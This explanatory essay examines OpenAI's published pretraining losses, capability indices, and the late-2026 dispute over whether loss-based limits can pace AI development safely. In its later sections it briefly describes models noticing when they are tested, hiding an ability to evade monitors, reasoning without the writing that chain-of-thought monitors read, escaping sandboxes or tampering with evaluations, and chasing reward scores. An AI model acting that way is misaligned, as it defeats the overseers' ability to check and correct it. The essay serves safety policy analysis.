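GPT-4.5's loss gives little evidence that the loss law failed, though the gain from extra compute may have been somewhat smaller than usual. Its loss on OpenAI's current test code is 0.876, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its own forecast for GPT-4.5, so only a rough check is possible. Later models reached 0.76 on the same code, so the floor on the loss must be lower than that, and GPT-4 must have been at least 0.15 above it. With the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann's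 constants, ten times the compute removes 30% of the loss above the floor, which would have brought GPT-4.5 to 0.865 or lower. The actual loss was slightly higher, but the exponent was estimated on different text with a different training recipe.

The link between loss and usefulness also held up better than GPT-4.5's reputation suggests. From GPT-3.5 to the first GPT-4o, loss fell from 0.99 to 0.904 and ECI rose from 118.6 to 128.3, or about 1.1 points for each 0.01 of loss. GPT-4.5 scored 137, above the 131.5 that its loss would predict at that rate, though the older models' scores are too uncertain for the difference to mean much.

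GPT-4.5 was disappointing mainly in comparison with o1, which scored higher despite having a weaker base model. Scaling laws for pretraining don't account for the method OpenAI used to achieve this.

### The losses published in late 2026

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 and proposed basing shared limits on such measurements. GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results.

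The decline accelerated sharply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to the losses by release date, excluding an unreleased internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

That ratio depends on a gentle first slope, which averages a period of fast decline with one of little change. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Epoch AI dates a year apart. It then differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out. The decline in 2026 is only about twice as fast as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

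OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. It also says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

OpenAI's internal forecasts may have predicted every one of these losses despite the break in the trend over time, because someone who fits a scaling law to a new recipe knows the recipe and the planned compute. OpenAI published neither the compute nor the forecasts, and outsiders can't recover the compute from the losses because nobody knows the floor. If the exponent is again 0.154 and the recipe is unchanged, going from GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 to 0.76 takes 17 times the compute with a floor of 0.5, and about 2,800 times with a floor of 0.7.

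Microsoft supplied the one direct comparison between companies. Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, as reporting a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set, measured with OpenAI's permission. Suleyman said this was in the same range as the loss of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so their losses per token are comparable, which isn't true of most pairs of developers.

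Anthropic followed on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026) published the loss curve of its Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That curve also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper that started this line of work, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he stresses that loss doesn't depend on the RL stage, and his comparison of loss with capability scores shows how much loss leaves out as a result.

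### How the capability index works

Kaplan's comparison uses Anthropic's internal version of ECI, known as AECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the original index, describes a statistical method similar to one that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark, so that

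expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. By the formula, GPT-4.5, with an ECI of 137.2, should score about 15% on ARC-AGI and 34% on WeirdML. OpenAI's o3, at 146.8, should score 57% and 53%. A ten-point gap in ECI can therefore produce a very large difference in scores on one benchmark and a moderate difference on another.

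Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on this scale, and every other score has meaning only relative to those two. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. METR's time horizon uses a 50% success rate, while AISI's uses 80%.

Scores for older models are considerably uncertain. The published interval for the first GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133, and the one for o3 from 144 to 149. Since publishing those figures, Epoch AI has switched to a Bayesian fit, which estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives a 90% interval for every model except the two anchors, whose scores are fixed by definition. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) describes the new intervals as better justified and says the method allows direct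 comparisons between models.

These intervals reflect noise in the benchmark results. They don't account for the possibility that a developer has tuned a model to popular benchmarks, which would make its score too high. A model's score can also shift when Epoch AI adds new benchmarks and models, even if the model's own results haven't changed.

Anthropic's version of the index uses different evidence. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on Anthropic's model card, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the two sets, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

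### Equal losses, unequal scores

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports the losses and AECI scores from Kaplan's comparison. The table adds Epoch AI's public scores, with their intervals. Epoch's score and interval for GPT-4o are for the first version of the model.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – | 118.6 (104.3–122.2) |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) |
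| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index and 18 or 19 points higher on the public one. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores well below o3 on both indexes. The intervals for GPT-4.5 and o3 on the public index don't overlap, so their ordering doesn't depend on noise in the scores or on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

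Claude models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss, but their AECI scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140. Their public scores are 130, 134 and 142.

OpenAI concedes the general point in its post, which lists among the measure's weaknesses that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower the loss. Some of the gain in the table also comes from compute used while answering. The public o1 and o3 scores are for high reasoning effort, so they combine the effects of RL and longer answers.

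Still, these comparisons come from a period when OpenAI's base models changed very little. If a developer makes a much better base model and keeps its RL recipe, loss may be a good guide to the improvement, as it roughly was from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5. But loss can't be used to rank models that have had very different amounts of RL.

### Why scores began to rise faster

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models, although OpenAI's first, o1-preview, did not come out until September. The ECI date may be too early because of how it was estimated. When an analyst fits two connected lines to scores that jump and then rise more steeply, the lines tend to meet before the jump.

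Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a more careful test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, scored them on how well they predicted the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on ECI, the time horizon and a combined mathematics index. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

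On the fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent RL training has not focused on. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. It also warns that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and RL is easiest to apply. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general speed-up than it looks.

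The loss figures for OpenAI's models strengthen the case that RL and longer reasoning drove recent gains. GPT-5.2's base model was little better than GPT-4's at predicting code, yet GPT-5.2 scored 26 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Better pretraining, as measured by loss, can't explain much of that difference. But RL, longer answers and more compute per answer all spread within the same few months, and Epoch AI couldn't separate their effects.

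Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up later. The trend line through its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. By Anthropic's calculation, Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, which puts it about five months ahead of the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on this jump, quotes Anthropic as crediting human research rather than help from AI, and considers larger-scale pretraining as another possible cause. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, was about one point above the line. This fits a cause specific to Mythos Preview, such as its pretraining, better than a general speedup in Anthropic's research.

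METR later investigated Anthropic using internal information and reached a different conclusion about the longer period. Mowshowitz summarizes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase. Some of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic had not released. From public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check its reasoning about how long the faster pace might last.

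Scaling up RL and using AI to help with research can overlap, because AI systems can help design the RL, but they have different implications for forecasts. Gains from scaling up RL should slow once it takes a large share of the compute budget, whereas help from AI could grow as the models improve. The 2026 fall in OpenAI's base-model loss gives a little evidence about their roles. RL comes after pretraining and can't directly lower that loss, so something else must have improved. In explaining the fall, OpenAI names research and compute ahead of automation.

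### Could OpenAI's curve be an artefact?

Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but doesn't rule it out, partly because OpenAI's test set is small. The small sample is probably not the main problem, because every model predicts the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the losses in a similar way.

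The tokenizer is a better candidate. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new one it introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 960 under the new one. If GPT-4's total loss on the file is 910, its loss is 0.91 per old token but 0.948 per new token, although its predictions are equally good. In this invented example, correcting for the change would raise the measured improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o from 0.006 to 0.044. An uncorrected change could hide progress around 2024 and exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it couldn't produce the 2026 decline unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Suleyman suggests reporting loss in bits per byte of text in future, which removes the problem because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

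Changes in training data could affect the recent figures too. OpenAI notes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they trained on. By the same logic, if the 2026 models trained on a larger share of code, the drop in their loss on this test would overstate the gain in their general ability.

ECI scores give a rough outside check. From the first GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, ECI rose by 24 points in 19 months, or 15 points a year, while OpenAI's loss barely moved. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra came less than a year after GPT-5.2 and scored 14 points above that model's earlier result, so the pace was at least 14 points a year, nowhere near a sevenfold acceleration. We would expect this if part of the steep fall were an artefact, but also if pretraining took over from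 RL as the main source of gains, so the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

The fall is probably not entirely an artefact. The model with a loss of 0.76 solved mathematics problems that earlier models had not. Microsoft's model also reached 0.819 on code from a rival's private codebase, so a model can reach a loss that low without accidentally training on the test. OpenAI could settle more of the question by publishing the same models' losses on several kinds of text, in bits per byte.

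### Forecasting across a change of recipe

A scaling law describes one recipe, while a trend over time assumes that developers will keep finding better recipes at the old rate. Neither would have produced good forecasts in 2024. If progress becomes 90% faster, as it did on ECI, a forecast that extends the old trend falls further behind each year by the amount of progress that used to take 0.9 years.

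Even a perfect forecast of loss would not have helped much in predicting o3's capabilities. A forecaster in May 2024 who knew that o3's base model would have a loss of 0.902 would have predicted an ECI score of about 128.5, using the relation between loss and ECI up to GPT-4o. o3 scored 146.8. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, the forecast would have been too low by between three and four doublings. The forecaster could not have fixed this by choosing a better curve, because the one that did best in Epoch AI's tests, a steeper line for reasoning models, can't be fitted before the first reasoning models exist.

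Training compute is also an unreliable guide to capability. According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less. That limit is less than three times the 3.8×10^25 FLOP used in 2024 to train the largest Llama 3 model, which has a public ECI score of 128. Kaplan's statement may not cover Anthropic's strongest models, so we can't infer from it how much compute a score of 160 needs. But anyone who assumed that a given ability would keep requiring as much compute as it did in 2024 would probably have expected it to arrive later than it did.

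After changing its recipe, a developer can correct its forecasts by training a new set of small models, as OpenAI presumably did before its 2026 runs. This works for the next model, whose recipe already exists, but not for the one after that if its recipe will include ideas nobody has had yet. AI's growing role in research also makes the gap between those ideas harder to predict.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when losses fall to about 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 rate, a developer at 0.76 would reach that range in roughly five to six months. He writes that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

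## Can scaling forecasts be used to set safety limits in advance?

Developers forecast loss much better than abilities, so anyone setting a safety limit before a model exists has to tie it to a quantity developers can already measure and hope that the danger rises with it. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about whether pretraining loss is a suitable quantity.

### OpenAI's argument for a loss limit

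In his November post for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's intelligence, and that later steps such as prompting, fine-tuning and RL draw out its latent abilities. On this view, new abilities come mainly from lower pretraining loss. His evidence is the record of OpenAI's models. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Models with losses below 0.8 had what he calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

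He also holds that nobody could have known in advance which ability would appear at which loss. He expects further abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but that expectation comes from "extrapolating from recent progress", not from a formula. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss axis.

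He considers this urgent because he thinks pretraining research could see a sudden run of breakthroughs as soon as 2027, as mathematics already has. Models would then help lower the loss of their successors, which would be even better researchers. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up, and he expects today's alignment audits to become less reliable as models get better at noticing when they are being tested.

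He therefore proposes that developers commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

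There may not be much time to agree on a limit. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, OpenAI's unreleased November model already has a loss of 0.732. At the 2026 rate of decline, OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 about two and a half months after that model and 0.68 after four months.

Pachocki concedes that loss has four weaknesses as a measure. Developers use different test data and training mixtures, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning. Finally, nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, and as models approach it, ever smaller drops in loss will mean ever larger gains in intelligence.

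Successive limits are hard to space because the floor on loss is unknown. With the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann's constants and a floor of 0.5, reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes 5.5 times the compute, and reducing it again to 0.64 takes another 10 times. If the floor is 0.6, the same two steps take 21 and about 380 times the compute. Limits set at equal intervals of loss could therefore allow a modest increase in compute at one step and a far larger one at the next.

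### Forecasting a quantity and forecasting a danger

An advantage of basing a limit on loss is that a developer can tell before starting a run whether the model will cross it. Marin's registered forecast for its Delphi run missed by 0.2%. At a loss of 0.76, an error of that size is 0.0015, much smaller than the 0.06 gap between 0.76 and 0.70. A developer that has just changed its recipe would need a new set of small runs first and should expect a larger error, but a modest safety margin could probably cover it.

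Scaling curves can predict when a model will reach a loss of 0.70, but no comparable method predicts whether it will then be able to run a cyberattack unaided or hide its intentions from a monitor. A loss limit would therefore work as a checkpoint, where developers stop and examine their models before continuing. They wouldn't need to know in advance what they would find, but they would need to be fairly sure that models that haven't reached the limit are safe.

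Jared Kaplan's reply for Anthropic is strongest on this question. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes him as writing that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A safety limit needs an upper bound, but a high loss doesn't rule out further capabilities, because RL may have added a great deal.

If developers had agreed in May 2024 not to train models to a loss below 0.90, the limit would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed the much stronger o3, whose loss was 0.902. A limit on capability scores would have stopped o3 instead, but it would also have left a gap, because a developer could later have applied heavy RL to GPT-4.5's base model.

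### Does ability come mainly from lower loss?

The early GPT models and the newest Claude models both fit Pachocki's premise. 机器之心 reports the losses of seven of these Claude models, from Fable 5 to an unreleased model from November 2026, along with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. When the models are ordered from highest to lowest loss, their scores rise at every step but one. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 suggests a less consistent pattern. But Anthropic was also improving its RL during those months, so the scores may have risen partly for that reason. Mowshowitz raises the same doubt about OpenAI's mathematics results.

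Capability indices did not reflect the much faster fall in OpenAI's losses during 2026, as they should have if loss were the main source of ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation from three METR researchers. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that OpenAI's progress has shifted over time between this skill and better pretraining. The indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so scores depend on both. METR calls this a hypothesis and published it as a lightly reviewed note.

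Pachocki could answer that RL only brings out abilities the model learned in pretraining. The evidence for this is mixed, and it may not matter much for safety. A model that can reliably carry out an attack is more dangerous than one that almost never succeeds, even if RL taught it nothing new.

Loss may be a very good guide to one kind of danger, though. Chain-of-thought monitors work only if the model has to write its reasoning down. OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as loss falls. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. The milestone Pachocki has in mind is a replacement for this type of monitor, so his choice of measure makes more sense for this danger than for AI risk in general.

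### Gaming the measure

Kaplan also worries about what would happen once developers had a reason to keep their loss high. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a developer could let the loss get worse at little commercial cost. 机器之心 lists several ways to do this without weakening the finished model:

- change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining
- add other training objectives alongside next-token prediction, or use a different one, such as text diffusion
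- leave a mismatch between the format of the test text and that of the training text

A developer that stopped optimizing for loss might end up doing any of these without intending to cheat. But a developer would have to make its product worse or misreport the results to lower a capability score.

The concern about the learning rate is plausible, since the final phase of training lowers loss enough to reverse rankings among unfinished models. An outside evaluator with access to the base model could counter that trick by finishing the learning-rate decay on ordinary text and measuring the loss again. Changes to the training objective would be harder to undo. Developers could also move the boundary between stages by adding next-token prediction to the RL stage, as Kaplan warns, and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* has already shown that mixing the two can work well.

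### Would a limit lead to riskier training?

Kaplan's remaining objection is that capping pretraining could encourage developers to apply much heavier RL to a smaller, cheaper base model. He considers this more dangerous, because a single badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores, and Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has linked some of its recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

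Kaplan supports this with misalignment scores from automated audits of four recent models, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, so the larger base models appeared better aligned. He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. The comparison suggests that larger base models are easier to align, but it doesn't vary the amount of RL, so it can't show that heavier RL on a small model would make it less aligned.

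RL would also be an inefficient substitute for pretraining. In Shen's chess experiments, RL reached a higher ceiling when the base model had a lower pretraining loss. Ord roughly estimates that a tenfold increase in RL compute yields about a third of the gain from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A loss limit would therefore probably slow progress, but o3 shows that models can still improve a lot with hardly any change in loss.

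Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another consequence that Anthropic mentions. Developers could use the time under a limit to look for better training methods. If they found some, the first run after the limit was lifted would bring a bigger jump in capability than any they would otherwise have made, just when evaluators most want small steps.

Much of this argument is against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki's limits would use "other measurements" as well. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, so the two disagree mainly about which measurement should determine when a developer has to stop.

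### Comparing laboratories

The proposal also has supporters outside OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who co-wrote the analysis of OpenAI's accelerating loss, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes for pacing AI. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI fully supported OpenAI's disclosure and committed Microsoft to publishing its own progress on a common test set. Researchers at Google DeepMind were less enthusiastic, and PYMNTS reports that they pointed out that a low loss doesn't prove a model is accurate.

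Safety limits shared across developers need comparable numbers, and most developers' losses aren't currently comparable. Anthropic's November model has a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's has 0.732, but each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Faisal, citing Kaplan's article, reports that only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared.

Part of the problem is that loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Bits per byte, the measure Suleyman suggests, corrects for this by spreading the total loss over the length of the file:

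bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (0.693 × number of bytes).

Suppose two models predict the same 4,000-byte file. Model A's tokenizer splits it into 1,000 tokens, with a loss of 0.80 nats per token. Model B's splits it into 1,250 tokens, with a loss of 0.66 nats per token. A is the better predictor because its total loss is 800 nats, compared with 825 for B, even though B's loss per token is much lower. Dividing each total by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts it to bits, and dividing by the file's 4,000 bytes then gives 0.289 bits per byte for A and 0.298 for B.

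Using bits per byte still leaves developers with the problem of choosing test data. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them as saying that the company's internal codebase is still their best held-out text. But a company's own models may be better suited to its style of code, and OpenAI can't give the code to every competitor. Suleyman describes Microsoft's access to the code as a special case. Lourie and colleagues found that swapping one held-out text for another can even change which model looks better.

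An independent body could keep a private collection of many kinds of text and run every developer's base model on it. Until that happens, Mowshowitz thinks it is enough for developers to publish comparable figures for their own successive models. Those figures would reveal a sudden acceleration within one company, but they wouldn't support a single limit for all developers.

### What Anthropic would measure instead

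Kaplan wants developers to track several measures together, including a capability index such as ECI, measured after RL. But capability tests, unlike loss, run out of hard questions. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that it could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. A limit in the middle of that interval would be very hard to enforce. In METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that such capabilities are getting harder to measure.

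Kaplan also proposes testing directly whether a model can evade monitors. Of the measures in the dispute, this one tests the danger most directly, so it depends least on a forecast. However, a model that recognizes the test may hide its ability to evade them. Kaplan argues that monitors can improve along with the models they watch. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that he expects stronger monitors to help catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation.

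A third measure is how much of AI research AI itself is doing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows what this might look like in practice:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Speedup of a small training program | about 3x (May 2025) | about 52x (April 2026) |
| Claude's next research step judged better than the person's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

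The bottom row covers only 129 moments when a researcher was about to make a wrong choice, so it makes the model look better than it is. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The direction of these figures is clear, but it is much less clear which value of any of them should make a developer stop.

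All of this depends on access to unreleased models. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 186.3 on the company's internal index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model, Fable 5.2. Unreleased models are also the most likely to speed up research. Kaplan therefore wants outside evaluators embedded in each company, with access similar to an employee's. 机器之心 reports that both companies have committed to this, but Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes OpenAI's commitment more cautiously, as "at least some form" of embedded evaluators.

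### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws already use training compute to set thresholds in advance. According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define the frontier models whose developers must meet safety obligations. The threshold doesn't prohibit anyone from training a larger model.

Compute is easier to forecast than loss because a developer chooses it. Measuring it requires no test set and doesn't depend on the tokenizer. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 10^26 FLOP, and Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish says some of these advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run. The developer would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments and synthetic data, but a threshold for single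 runs doesn't count those uses.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would cover more models, though perhaps not for long. By the 6ND formula, pretraining the base model of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 took about 6×10^24 FLOP, which is already below that threshold, while the largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, is above it. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only about two years of progress.

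Loss reflects improvements in pretraining better than compute does, because better methods lower it just as extra compute does. One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, told Pachocki's readers that for this reason he thought perplexity was a much better measure for pacing than compute alone, though he wasn't sure it was exactly the right one. However, loss doesn't capture gains from RL, whereas a compute threshold can at least count the operations spent on it.

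### Using forecasts to time safety tests

Developers have also used scaling laws more modestly, to decide when to test. In their first versions, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) called for tests of dangerous abilities at every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for every sixfold increase. Effective compute is raw compute adjusted for better methods, or roughly the compute that older methods would need to produce an equally good model. This is the same idea as Microsoft's efficiency gain.

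With such a schedule, a developer has to assume that a model which passes one test by a good margin won't become dangerous before the next, but doesn't have to forecast the danger itself. That assumption is reasonable only if capabilities improve smoothly. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between its two largest versions, the larger of which used about 13 times as much compute. If OpenAI had tested the smaller version and then again at every fourfold increase in compute, only one test would have fallen between the two.

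Test schedules based on effective compute also miss gains made after pretraining if the developer estimates effective compute from pretraining loss. By that measure, o3 was hardly an advance on GPT-4o and would not have triggered a new test. Anthropic and Google DeepMind allowed for this by also calling for tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress. AISI's hacking agents completed much longer tasks when they had more tokens, so even a well-timed test could miss a dangerous ability if its token budget were small.

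Kaplan favours a safeguard, suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that needs no forecast. After training a new frontier model, a developer would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research, while evaluators tested it. Forecasts would still help them prepare. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and to have outsiders or colleagues attack the safety arguments for those models, by the time anyone first uses one. Developers can use a loss forecast to estimate when that will be.
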